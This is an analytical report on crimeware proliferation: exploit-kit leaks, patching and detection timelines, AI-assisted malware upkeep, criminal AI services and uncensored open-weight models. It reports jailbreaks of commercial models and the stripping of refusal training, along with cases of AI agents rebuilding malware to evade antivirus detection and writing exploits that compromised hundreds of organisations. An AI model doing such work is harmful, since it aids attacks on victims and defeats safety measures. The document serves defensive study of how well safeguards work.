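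Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that it remains unclear how the kit leaked. One possible source is a case reported by Uren (2025), in which Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor who had worked for a business that became part of Trenchant, pleaded guilty to selling eight exploit components to a Russian broker. The broker claims to supply buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Nobody has shown that Coruna was among the items sold. Even if it was, the sale would not explain how the kit later reached criminals in China, who could have bought it, stolen it, or copied it from an attack.

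Coruna went from one known operator to three in ten months. The number of operators grew slowly, but the third attacked everyone it could, so the number of possible victims must have grown far more.

### DarkSword before and after its leak

DarkSword, a newer iPhone kit, did leak publicly, so we can compare its use before and after the leak. It chains six flaws and works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) identifies several users from before the leak, including two customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company.

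| First seen | User | Where the targets were |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | UNC6748 | Saudi Arabia |
| Late November 2025 | A customer of PARS Defense | Turkey |
| December 2025 | UNC6353, which had also used Coruna | Ukraine |
| January 2026 | Another customer of PARS Defense | Malaysia |

Google published its findings on 18 March 2026. According to Dataconomy, a new version of the DarkSword kit appeared on GitHub on 23 March. The Hacker News (2026) reported that somebody had apparently copied it from websites UNC6353 had hacked. That would have been fairly easy, since DarkSword is written entirely in JavaScript, which websites send to browsers. In TechRepublic's *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack*, a co-founder of the phone-security company iVerify called the leaked files "way too easy to repurpose".

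The first known new user of the tool appeared three days after the leak. Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users* reports that on 26 March the security company Proofpoint saw a surge of emails from TA446, a Russia-linked group that is separate from UNC6353 and had not previously targeted Apple devices. Proofpoint blocked the messages sent to its own customers, but it isn't clear whether any of the attacks worked.

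Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *What Is DarkSword?* that at least seven unrelated operators, and probably eight, had DarkSword by the end of July. Four users had appeared in the four and a half months before the leak, or about 0.9 a month. At that rate, there would have been about eight by the end of July even without the leak.

If Censys's total of seven or eight operators includes the four earlier users, the formula implies that the leak added almost none. If all seven or eight are new, the leak added three or four. TA446's use of the leaked version suggests that zero is too low, but in either case the number of operators did not grow sharply within four months. The kind of user changed more. The earlier users were spies and customers of surveillance companies, while later ones included criminals seeking cryptocurrency.

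The number of variants can be a misleading measure of how far a kit has spread. In April, Censys examined the kit's files on 100 websites and found 24 combinations, two of which accounted for 63 of the sites. The parts that steal data were the same wherever Censys found them, while one file that picks the exploit for each iOS version existed in 14 versions. Censys concluded that a single operator probably ran the whole set, using a few standard builds. That is plausible, but identical files are weak evidence for it, because anyone who downloaded the leaked kit would have them. The operator's login pages are better evidence because, as far as Censys describes, they were not part of the leak.

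Website counts have grown much larger since then. In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026) reported that researchers at Ohey had found 3,821 gambling sites sending iPhones to Coruna or DarkSword. These made up 57% of the sites Ohey had seen loading the same page, which chooses a kit for each phone. But all 3,821 promoted one casino through one affiliate link, so a single operator may run them all.

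Another operation bought online adverts that led iPhone users to the kits. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links more than 480 advertising domains to it between May and November 2026. The operation also had code for a newer kit, GhostWave, which reuses DarkSword's loader and targets phones patched against DarkSword. Some of GhostWave's files were missing, so we know someone was adapting the leaked code but not whether the result worked. The researchers learned some of this because one of the operation's servers had exposed its source code, which other criminals could also have copied.

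Victim counts are the least certain measure of spread. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one person whose iPhone two separate groups attacked with different versions of DarkSword, so adding up each group's victims would count that person twice. Two groups also used DeadTag, a service that sells web traffic, to deliver the kits. Sites in DeadTag's network received an estimated 135 million visits a month, but the researchers did not report how many phones the kits infected. Most visits would not have led to an attack, since the kits work only on certain iOS versions and DeadTag sent only some visitors to them.

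iVerify's own data come closer to counting infections. Nearly one in 900 scans of consumers' iPhones showed signs of spyware. Antipov (2026), in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов*, reports that ordinary cybercriminals were behind three-quarters of infections. People who scan their phones may already suspect a problem, though, and some scan repeatedly, so it would be wrong to apply the one-in-900 rate to all iPhones.

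### Leaks that nobody studies

Estimates of spread based on well-known leaks such as Zeus and Mirai are much too high for a typical leak, because those leaks became well known by spreading. If a seller's ransomware leaks and nobody uses it, no security company writes a report and no researcher counts its variants.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 tools leak. Ninety gain no new operators, nine gain three each, and one gains 33, like Mirai. That makes 60 new operators, an average of 0.6 per leak. A researcher who could find only the ten leaks that somebody used would report an average of six, and one who studied only the famous case would report 33.

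As with sold tools, a rare success can still raise the average. If someone used the most successful leak to build a product with 280 customers, as may have happened with Citadel, the total would rise to 340 and the average to 3.4. We can't tell from the published cases how often this happens, because they leave out most failures.

Calleja and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their collection. About 70% of it consists of viruses, many of them old, because early virus writers often published their code. Newer and more sophisticated malware was harder to obtain. The collection is useful for seeing what kinds of code criminals copy, but not for estimating what share of leaked tools they adopt.

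Published counts probably overstate how often leaked tools spread but understate how many operators use those that do spread. Coruna passed between groups for months before outsiders noticed, and groups that use a tool sparingly may never be caught. Censys calls its count of DarkSword sites a minimum because new sites go unrecognised for days.

A better study would begin with the leaks, before anyone knows which will spread. Researchers could list every piece of malware source code posted on GitHub and the main criminal forums in a given month, test which ones work, and follow all of them for two years, since some versions of Babuk emerged a year or more after its code leaked. They would record leaks that gained no new operators as carefully as the others, and would not count a download or a copied repository as a user.

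Until such a study exists, an estimate for a tool like GTG-5004's ransomware should assume that a leak would most likely add no operators, because the tool would have to compete with Babuk's code and LockBit's builder, which are also free and have worked in real attacks. The high case should allow for 10 to 30 operators, in line with Babuk and Mirai, plus any customers those operators gain by selling products based on the code. A kit with rare iPhone exploits needs a higher starting figure, since at least one new group picked up DarkSword within three days.

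## Estimate how long a copied tool stays useful

A tool used by 50 criminals does far more harm if it works for a year than if it fails after a day. The estimate therefore depends on the tool's useful life, which is how long it works before patches, detection or takedowns make it worthless. Patches matter most for tools that break in through software flaws, such as exploit kits. Ransomware and password stealers usually don't depend on one particular flaw, so antivirus detection matters more for them.

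Neither a patch nor a new detection rule protects every victim on the same day, so most tools lose value gradually.

### How quickly patches take effect

A patch closes a flaw only on the computers whose owners install it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports how long owners take to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, using more than a billion records from the security company Qualys. In 2025, 35% of vulnerable installations were still unpatched 28 days after CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of a patch in the near future.

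A simple curve fits the 2025 figures. If 9% of computers stay unpatched all year and owners patch the rest at a steady rate, the share still vulnerable after t days is:

9% + 91% × e^(−0.045t)

Adding up the daily shares gives an average of 53 vulnerable days per computer in the first year. The 9% of computers that nobody patches account for 33 of those days. A seller who finishes an exploit later has fewer of those days left to use.

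| Exploit ready after | Computers still vulnerable that day | Average vulnerable days left in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 100% | 53 |
| 3 days | 89% | 50 |
| 28 days | 35% | 36 |
| 90 days | 11% | 25 |

An exploit that arrives three months late misses only about half of the year's exposure. This helps explain why the sellers Allodi studied could replace their exploits slowly, although people may have patched at a different speed in the 2010s.

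*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) suggests slower patching, with a median of 87 days from disclosure for exploited flaws, compared with about 18 days on the curve above. Part of the gap may be because Qualys's customers pay for help with finding flaws, and because Qualys counts from the day CISA lists a flaw rather than from disclosure. A steady patching rate with a median of 87 days would leave the average computer vulnerable for about 119 days of the first year, so the estimate should be run with both 53 and 119 days.

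Patching also seems to be slowing. CyberScoop reported Verizon's finding that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. Verizon also found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. According to Abbasi, defenders closed more flaws than ever, but the number of vulnerable installations grew faster.

### How quickly attackers start

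*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation. Attackers could exploit 34 of the flaws without a password or any action by the victim, which would suit an unskilled buyer.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found a much longer median of 80 days for the first half of the year, down from 120 in 2025. The difference is probably mainly because Garrity's company, VulnCheck, counted every flaw first known to be exploited in that period, however old it was. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks down the 495 flaws by age. Attackers exploited 191 of them before publication or within a month after it, but 148 were more than a year old, including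 55 that were more than four years old. A flaw can therefore become useful to criminals long after most people have patched it.

Google's Mandiant investigators measure how long after a patch's release attacks begin. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. By 2025 the average was an estimated −7 days, which Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes to mean that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists. But a few very early attacks can pull an average below zero, so the figure doesn't show that most attacks begin before a patch exists. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data on or before the day of publication.

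It is less clear how much AI has contributed. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen sharply. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

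*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person directed several hundred AI agents at print-management servers in late August 2026. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations. On the curve above, more than four-fifths of computers would still be vulnerable after four days.

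### Secret exploits last longer

An exploit lasts longest if nobody outside the group using it knows about the flaw. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) describe their 2012 study of how long such exploits last. They started with malicious files that antivirus software had linked to known flaws, then searched download records from 11 million computers to find when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, someone had been using a zero-day exploit.

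A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

After these flaws were disclosed, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras also recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files a day exploiting the flaws. Some were probably the same exploit altered to look different, but the researchers doubted that this explained the whole increase and thought other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked.

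Disclosure lets defenders write patches and detection rules, but it also reveals to other criminals which flaw to attack. A tool can do most of its harm after it has begun to lose value, as EternalBlue did after Microsoft released a patch.

The 312-day average is probably too low for the software flaws studied, because the download records began in 2008 and could not show earlier attacks. The method also missed many attacks delivered through web pages or non-executable files, and covered only Windows computers running Symantec's software. The average doesn't measure how long a typical crimeware product stays useful, since these products usually rely on flaws that are already public.

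### Why wide use speeds up detection

Antivirus software can recognise a malicious file by its signature, a pattern taken from a copy that somebody has already examined. Once a security company has the pattern, its software can block the same file wherever it is installed. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does, such as encrypting many files at once, so it can catch a program that nobody has seen before.

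A file made for one attack is hard to catch by signature. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an AI-written script that an intruder used to map a company's network. Huntress, the security company that recovered the script, found that traditional signatures didn't work against it because it was unique. Selling that script to 50 people would remove this advantage, which is why some crypter sellers limit how many customers share a disguise.

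Suppose each criminal makes one attack a day, and one attack in 1,000 gives a security company a copy of the tool. On average, a company would get its first copy after 1,000 days if the tool had one user, but after only 20 days if it had 50. In both cases, criminals would make about 1,000 attacks with the tool first.

The wider group does more harm only while the security companies prepare and distribute a signature. If that takes five days, one user makes five more attacks and 50 users make 250. The totals are 1,005 and 1,250, so having 50 times as many users increases the number of attacks by only 24%. If N is the number of users, r is the chance that one user exposes the tool on a given day and T is the delay in days, the average number of attacks is:

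1/r + N × T

Multiplying reach by a fixed useful life would put the harm from the second group 50 times higher. The formula assumes that a signature stops the tool completely, though, and many victims have no antivirus software or an outdated version. Reach matters more for those victims, and also if the seller disguises each customer's copy differently, because detecting one copy then doesn't expose the rest.

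Widely used tools do become less common, but it can take years. Beacon, the remote-control component of a commercial security-testing product called Cobalt Strike, was popular with criminals and was the malware Mandiant saw most often for five years. Help Net Security reports that it appeared in more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Better detection may be one reason, but criminals may also have found tools they preferred.

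### How upkeep multiplies the effect of safeguards

A seller can keep a tool useful for longer by replacing an exploit that patches have blocked or changing a file that antivirus software recognises. If the seller uses a model for this work, each update gives the developer another chance to refuse the request or ban the seller. If nobody updates the finished program, the seller doesn't need the model for it again.

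Suppose a product could work for five periods, each ending when defenders catch up, so that it needs four rebuilds. If each rebuild succeeds with probability s and one failure ends the product, the chance that it lasts throughout is s^4. The average number of working periods is:

1 + s + s² + s³ + s⁴

| Chance that each rebuild succeeds | Chance of lasting all five periods | Average number of working periods |
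|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 66% | 4.1 |
| 60% | 13% | 2.3 |
| 17% | 0.1% | 1.2 |

In the earlier example with q at 1% and d at 5%, a seller's chance of getting a tool was 60% with five accounts and 17% with one. The last two rows show what would happen if every rebuild were as hard as the first build and the seller had the same number of new accounts each time.

If every period did equal harm, safeguards that cut the chance of each rebuild from 100% to 60% would reduce the harm from an existing product by 54%. If they also cut the chance of the first build to 60%, the average useful life would fall to 1.4 periods, a reduction of 72%. For a finished program that needs no upkeep, cutting the chance of the first build to 60% would prevent only 40% of the harm.

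Real rebuilds are probably easier than the first build, because the seller already has working code and a request to change part of it may look like ordinary debugging. One failed attempt also need not end the product. If the seller can try each rebuild twice, with a 60% chance of success each time, the chance of completing each rebuild is 84% and the product lasts an average of 3.6 working periods.

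How long a tool stays useful also depends on how often it must be rebuilt. Some of the crypter sellers described earlier changed their disguises every day. If a product needed a successful rebuild every day for a year, even a 99% success rate would give it an average life of 97 days. Allodi's sellers went months between new exploits, so safeguards would have had far fewer chances to interfere.

However, much of this work doesn't need a language model. More than a decade ago, Bilge and Dumitras counted thousands of new malicious files a day, and a seller can now buy a new disguise cheaply from a crypter service. The calculation should include only the rebuilds for which the seller would use a model.

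### How well AI-made malware avoids detection

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples of AI-linked malware from its own analysis system, VirusTotal and published research. Only 12 of them (3%) had appeared on customers' devices that the company monitored, and its products detected all 12.

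Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research groups believe criminals wrote partly with a language model. Unit 42 describes seven variants built between 1 and 6 January 2025, although its list of files labels eight as FunkSec. It regards this pace as a sign of AI-assisted development. That is plausible, but a programmer can also produce several builds in a week by making small changes to the same code.

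FunkSec's variants shared a codebase and behaved similarly. They tried to turn off Windows' built-in antivirus software, deleted backup copies and replaced the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note. A new build can evade a signature written for the old file, but defenders can still recognise these actions. To avoid behavioural detection, the developer would have had to change how the ransomware worked, which is harder than producing another file.

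The study is weaker evidence about today's malware than its publication date suggests. Its device data run from December 2024 to June 2025, so they end more than a year before publication and before the release of much more capable models.

The 3% figure doesn't mean that 97% of AI-made attacks fail, because Unit 42 included anything with a link to AI, even cryptocurrency miners whose only link was "ChatGPT" in their filenames. Many of the other samples were researchers' demonstrations or files that companies used to test their own defences, so nobody had tried to attack a customer with them. The most widespread sample, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 classed it as a trojanised AI application but did not show that a model had written its code.

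The 12 detections out of 12 also come from a small sample. If the samples were independent, a true miss rate as high as 22% would produce a perfect score about one time in 20. But most were FunkSec, so they were not independent. Counting each of the five malware families once raises that upper limit to 45%. The company also sells the products that made the detections, and its records might not include attacks those products missed.

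Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched malware collections between February 2025 and February 2026 for signs of AI-written code, such as emoji and tutorial-style comments, and found 22,331 files. When it collected them, signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of the files, and only 16% had 40 or more detections. This result at first seems to conflict with Unit 42's.

The two results are compatible because Arctic Wolf counted signature detections of files in collections, while Unit 42 counted detections by any method on protected devices. When Arctic Wolf tested some of its samples in a laboratory, its own product blocked most of them before they could start, and the samples left visible traces at several stages. Arctic Wolf sells detection products too, so both companies have an interest in showing that signatures alone are not enough.

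Some of the 39% may not have been a threat. The search rule that found the most files looked for emoji in scripts, and harmless scripts can contain emoji too. Arctic Wolf examined only 92 files by hand, and some of those could not run because the model had used a component that did not exist. A low detection count may therefore mean that a file evaded antivirus software, that it was too new for anyone to have examined, or that it did not work.

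Neither company measured how long a working sample stayed undetected, the figure needed for this estimate. Researchers could obtain it by scanning the same files every day and recording when each security product first detected each one. They would first need to confirm that the malware worked, and they would need to report signature and behavioural detection separately.

Arctic Wolf did find one example of a tool with sustained upkeep, a password stealer called NyxStealer that was sold as a service. It went through six generations, and its code had signs of AI help. Arctic Wolf thought its developers combined the speed of AI with careful refinement by people. NyxStealer is closer to the five-period product in the calculation than FunkSec's burst of builds was, though Arctic Wolf did not report how long each generation stayed useful.

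### Whether AI upkeep makes sellers depend on a model

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group mentioned earlier, is the clearest case of automated upkeep. According to Anthropic, the group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. If the malware was detected, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it no longer was, then placed the new version on temporary servers for use in attacks. The operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that controlled this process. The group also tried to block security updates on infected computers to keep new detection signatures from reaching them.

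Anthropic argues that, at least in theory, AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, who used to slow an attacker down by releasing a new signature. It doesn't report how long each rebuilt version lasted. The case shows that criminals could automate upkeep, but not how often the rebuilds would succeed for them.

A seller would need to rebuild more often than GTG-20006, because security companies would get copies sooner. GTG-20006 had chosen more than 20 organisations to target, while a popular product may have many customers attacking as many people as they can. If each rebuild carried a 5% chance of a ban, a seller who rebuilt once a month would be banned after 20 months on average, and one who rebuilt every day after 20 days. So if the seller can use only a monitored model, usage monitoring has more chances to catch the seller of a popular product than of an unpopular one.

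Sellers often have other options. More than half of the files that Arctic Wolf reviewed by hand had names beginning with "deepseek", the name of a Chinese company whose R1 model is open-weight. Some files also contained citation marks that DeepSeek's web-search mode adds to its answers, which suggests that some people were using the company's online service. DeepSeek could in principle have monitored them there, but they could have run R1 themselves instead.

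An open-weight model can be good enough to maintain a copied tool even if it is weaker than the best models. Poireault cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Changing a working program is usually easier than writing it, so a seller might need a leading model to build the tool but only an older one to maintain it. Replacing a blocked exploit is harder, but the agents that attacked the print-management servers wrote their exploits with a cheap open-weight model.

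Using AI to update tools therefore probably helps sellers evade signature detection more than it makes them depend on a monitored model. The FunkSec builds suggest that it helps less against behavioural detection, and it cannot make an old exploit work on a patched computer.

The upkeep calculation can include the chance that a seller switches to another method. Suppose safeguards leave the seller a 60% chance of completing each rebuild on a monitored model, and a seller who fails there has an 80% chance of finishing it another way. Each rebuild then succeeds 92% of the time, and the product lasts an average of 4.3 periods. The safeguards reduce its harm by 15%, compared with 54% if the seller had no alternative.

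## Subtract what criminals would have had anyway

Stopping a tool prevents less harm if criminals can cause the same harm some other way. The replaceable share is the fraction of a tool's harm that would have happened anyway with other tools or models. If this share is 70%, stopping the tool prevents only 30% of the harm estimated from its reach and useful life.

A seller whom the model refuses may make the same program by hand or with another model. If the seller gives up, would-be buyers may buy or download a different program. The estimate has to allow for both.

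### How to bound the replaceable share

The first step is to list what criminals could get on the date the tool went on sale, because an alternative that appeared a year later could not have replaced it before then. For a $400 ransomware program like GTG-5004's, the list for early 2025 might look like this:

| Alternative | Cost | Quality | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked builder, such as LockBit's | Free | Worked in real attacks, but comes with no support | Little |
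| Leaked source code, such as Babuk's | Free | Worked in real attacks | Programming |
| Joining LockBit as an affiliate | $777 and a share of each ransom | Includes a panel for negotiating with victims | Little programming |
| A new program written with an uncensored open-weight model | Free, apart from the computer | Uncertain | Enough to find and fix faults |

LockBit's free builder looks like a better deal than an unknown seller's $400 program. But buyers who pay the $400 may not know about the builder, may want a seller who answers questions, or may expect antivirus software to recognise LockBit. Some of them would not have switched to LockBit if the $400 program hadn't existed, so the replaceable share is below 100% even with a good, cheap alternative.

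The last step is therefore to estimate how many of the same buyers would have switched to an alternative. Their history gives some evidence. Suppose a program has 50 buyers, of whom 20 had used other ransomware before, 10 could not have operated any of the alternatives, and 20 left no clues. Then between 40% and 80% would have switched, depending on the 20 who left no clues. If the alternatives do three-quarters as much harm per user, switching would replace between 30% and 60% of the harm.

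The seller's own alternatives raise the share further. If a is the chance that the seller would have made an equivalent program anyway, s is the share of buyers who would otherwise have switched, and v is the harm each of them would do compared with the original, the replaceable share is:

R = a + (1 − a) × s × v

If a is 50%, the range rises to 65–80%. The value of a should exclude other companies' monitored models if the count of attempts already includes the seller's accounts with those companies. Counting them twice would make safeguards look less useful than they are.

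Takedowns could provide better figures for s. After the authorities close a rented service, researchers could check how many of its customers appear at a rival within a few months. They would need to follow individual customers, because the rival might have grown even without the takedown.

### What forum members gain from AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) is the most thorough study of whether ordinary cybercriminals benefit from AI. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Searching it for AI keywords, they found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

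Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 300 at random across dates and forums, and another 300 across the subjects that a computer program had identified. A language model picked out the other 2,603 as about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The archive holds 100 million posts, but the conclusions depend on how the researchers interpreted a much smaller number.

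The automated methods were less reliable than the reading. About four-fifths of the threads the language model selected were relevant, but the model was almost always wrong about details, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle, so the researchers ignored those labels. Its selection also misrepresented the forums because it favoured long threads about coding. The random samples showed that members mostly used AI for other things, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money.

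Hughes and colleagues found that AI gave people with few skills little beyond what ready-made scripts already offered. Members who could already program found it useful, mainly for routine tasks like looking up errors, and often for their legitimate jobs or hobbies. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability or to make remote-control malware harder to detect. When one member described using DeepSeek to disguise malware, another joked that a security analyst assigned to it could go home after an hour.

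Many newcomers, who valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, also had little interest in learning from a chatbot. AI did change some parts of the business, mainly running large numbers of fake accounts, mass-producing web pages and some kinds of romance fraud.

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, many members had adopted Claude for coding, as programmers elsewhere had. They still used it mostly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Members also kept announcing finished AI-assisted projects and then complaining that they couldn't make money from them, which suggests that the market is close to the saturated case.

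These results suggest that criminals would have had a large share of ordinary crimeware without the model. Unskilled buyers already have working scripts, and the sellers who benefit most from a model could often have managed without it. The results are weaker evidence about tools with no ready-made equivalent.

### What the forums show about safeguards

Hughes and colleagues criticize the AI industry's claims, but they found good evidence that its safeguards make crime harder. In early posts, forum members celebrated successful jailbreaks. After late 2024, they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. By 2026, the methods they shared had become more elaborate.

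Many members turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working because no company can update a copy on someone's own computer. But they found these models slower and generally much less useful, and they needed a powerful computer to run them. Members who preferred an online service often reported that DeepSeek was less strict than the American models.

Prices are another sign of how easily people could get the same material elsewhere. In 2023 one group advertised fake nude pictures of real women at $1 each, or $75 for 90. Customers would have little reason to pay if any free image generator made such pictures on request. The researchers contrast this with early 2026, when users of the Grok image generator on X could produce sexualised images of real people without special skill. They suggest tracking the price of such services to measure how well some safeguards work.

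The complaints show that safeguards slow criminals down, but not how many crimes they prevented. A jailbreak that works for only a week is a nuisance for someone who needs help every day, but a week may be long enough for a seller to finish a program. The researchers say safeguards cannot deter a motivated attacker. In their view, safeguards help by making misuse too troublesome to carry out on a large scale, and resale weakens that benefit because only the seller has to get past them.

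### Why Anthropic reached a different view

Anthropic argued in its August 2025 threat report that AI had lowered the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime, and cited GTG-5004, who apparently could not have written the malware without AI. If such cases are typical, refusals prevent much more harm than the forum study implies.

The sides disagree partly because they can observe different things. Forum posts show what people ask for, what they pay and what frustrates them, but rarely what a member typed into a model or whether the resulting program worked. The archive also leaves out invite-only groups and people who deal in private, and a seller doesn't need to tell customers that a model wrote the product.

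Hughes and colleagues accept that successful users may keep quiet, but argue that real gains would still have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, as earlier innovations did. This argument is persuasive when many people could sell a technique, but less so when a single seller's advantage depends on competitors not knowing about it.

Anthropic can read the requests and answers, so it can tell that a particular user relied on Claude for a particular piece of code. But it can't see what that user would have done if Claude had refused.

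Both views could be right. Suppose 10,000 novices try to build malware with a model and all but five fail. A forum study would correctly find that AI does little for novices, while a developer that caught the five would correctly report that people without skills had built working malware. Resale makes the rare success matter more than the average experience, because if each of the five sold a program to 50 customers, 250 criminals would have a new tool.

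Neither kind of data compares similar people with and without a model. A controlled trial could do that by giving one group of novices a model and another only free public scripts and guides. Both groups would then attempt the same harmless stand-in tasks, and the difference in how many finished would show how much the model added.

### Criminal AI services

Some sellers offer criminals access to a model that will answer anything. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 such services and projects using data from 2023. Only 14 were commercial services, which the researchers found through 25 adverts among 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. The other 198 were chatbots that people had set up on two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT.

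On the older dark-web markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, the median price of malware was only about $5. Lin and colleagues concluded that these services were a cheap way to get malware, because the most expensive one cost $199 a month while a computer worm on an underground forum cost $399. But they compared the services with only one product, and that worm was already finished, whereas a subscriber still had to get a working program out of the model.

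The study's revenue figure for WormGPT, the best known of the services, also seems too high. Two payment addresses received 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, which the paper values at $28,325. But the amounts it lists, about 0.24 bitcoin and 2.4 ether, were worth around $11,000 at the time, or about $130 a payment, which is close to the advertised price of €109 a month. WormGPT therefore had at most about 84 paying customers through those addresses. The researchers paid for access but never received it, and other buyers reported the same.

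An advert can also outlast its service. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 adverts were still up, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they ran on, and two because their websites had closed.

More recent services also tend to depend on the AI companies they claim to be independent of. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found no criminal service at the end of 2025 that had built its own model and ran it on its own computers. Most sold jailbroken access to commercial models. Trellix describes newer offers, including MessiahGPT and APEX AI, in *Weaponized AI* (2026), but could not independently verify their claims.

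| Service | What the seller claimed | What researchers could establish |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | Access by email as soon as the customer paid | Lin and colleagues paid and received nothing |
| EscapeGPT, 2023 | Better than WormGPT and cheaper | It wrote malicious code that compiled and that VirusTotal did not flag, but had closed by March 2024 |
| Xanthorox, 2025 | Its own uncensored model on local servers, for $300 a month | Ciancaglini and Sancho found that it apparently ran on mainstream models |
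| MessiahGPT, 2026 | A model trained from scratch without limits, from $8 a month | Trellix confirmed only that the service was online |
| APEX AI, 2026 | A complete attack plan for any chosen target | Trellix saw a sample plan in the advert but could not verify it |

Even the EscapeGPT result is a limited test, since code can compile and go unflagged without doing what the buyer wants.

A possibly related seller, who charges $100 a month for a service called APEX-AI, tells customers that one request won't produce a masterpiece because serious work takes skill with AI. The seller also released an exploit that the service is said to have made, but it appears to target a WinRAR flaw that several groups had already exploited. The adverts show that sellers expect demand, but not that customers can do anything new. Trellix, which sells security products, still takes the market as evidence that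 AI is steadily making advanced attacks easier.

Two other security companies are more sceptical about the branded services. Rapid7 describes many of those on sale by early 2026 as short-lived, deceptive or rebranded, though it considers the demand real. ReliaQuest found that forum members increasingly preferred to manipulate mainstream models or use uncensored open-weight ones.

A service that secretly runs on a commercial model, as Xanthorox apparently did, should not count as a separate alternative to that model. Counting every branded service would overstate the replaceable share.

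### Models with their safeguards removed

Criminals could also turn to open-weight models, since no developer can cut off their access. Most of these models are released with refusal training, but other people can modify them to remove it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) mentions a team that removed most of the protections from a large model for under $200.

Sokhansanj counted 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and tested 20. These complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The count is approximate because the search terms included "roleplay" and may have caught models that nobody had altered to remove refusals. The test also measured compliance more than ability.

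Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and found a larger number. They mapped how 17,104 models descended from one another and from their training data, and identified 11,598 as uncensored. They checked 84 of these, and all were uncensored. People had downloaded 25 of the models more than a million times each. But the most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model released without safeguards, so most of its users were probably not criminals.

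The same study found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced members showed newcomers how to build their own cheap versions of WormGPT and shared scripts to help. Closing the paid service would have made little difference to the people they taught.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the newest count, found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies from January 2024 to early March 2026. Most of the copies were compressed to run on ordinary computers. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a free tool automated the work in November 2025. Hugging Face no longer hosts one account that had published 936 of the copies, but versions of them survive elsewhere.

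10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models, and classed 411 of them (25%) as plainly malicious. A language model did the classifying, and nobody checked its accuracy. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators, while 37% were general chatbots. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, when uncensored models had become easy to install. The surge in new models came months later, so convenience seems to have mattered more to many users than the number of models available.

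These counts don't measure how well the models write malware. About 41% of the models in the 10a Labs data had between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), making them small enough to run on many laptops. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored model people could run themselves was as powerful as the version of Google's Gemini that Xanthorox apparently used.

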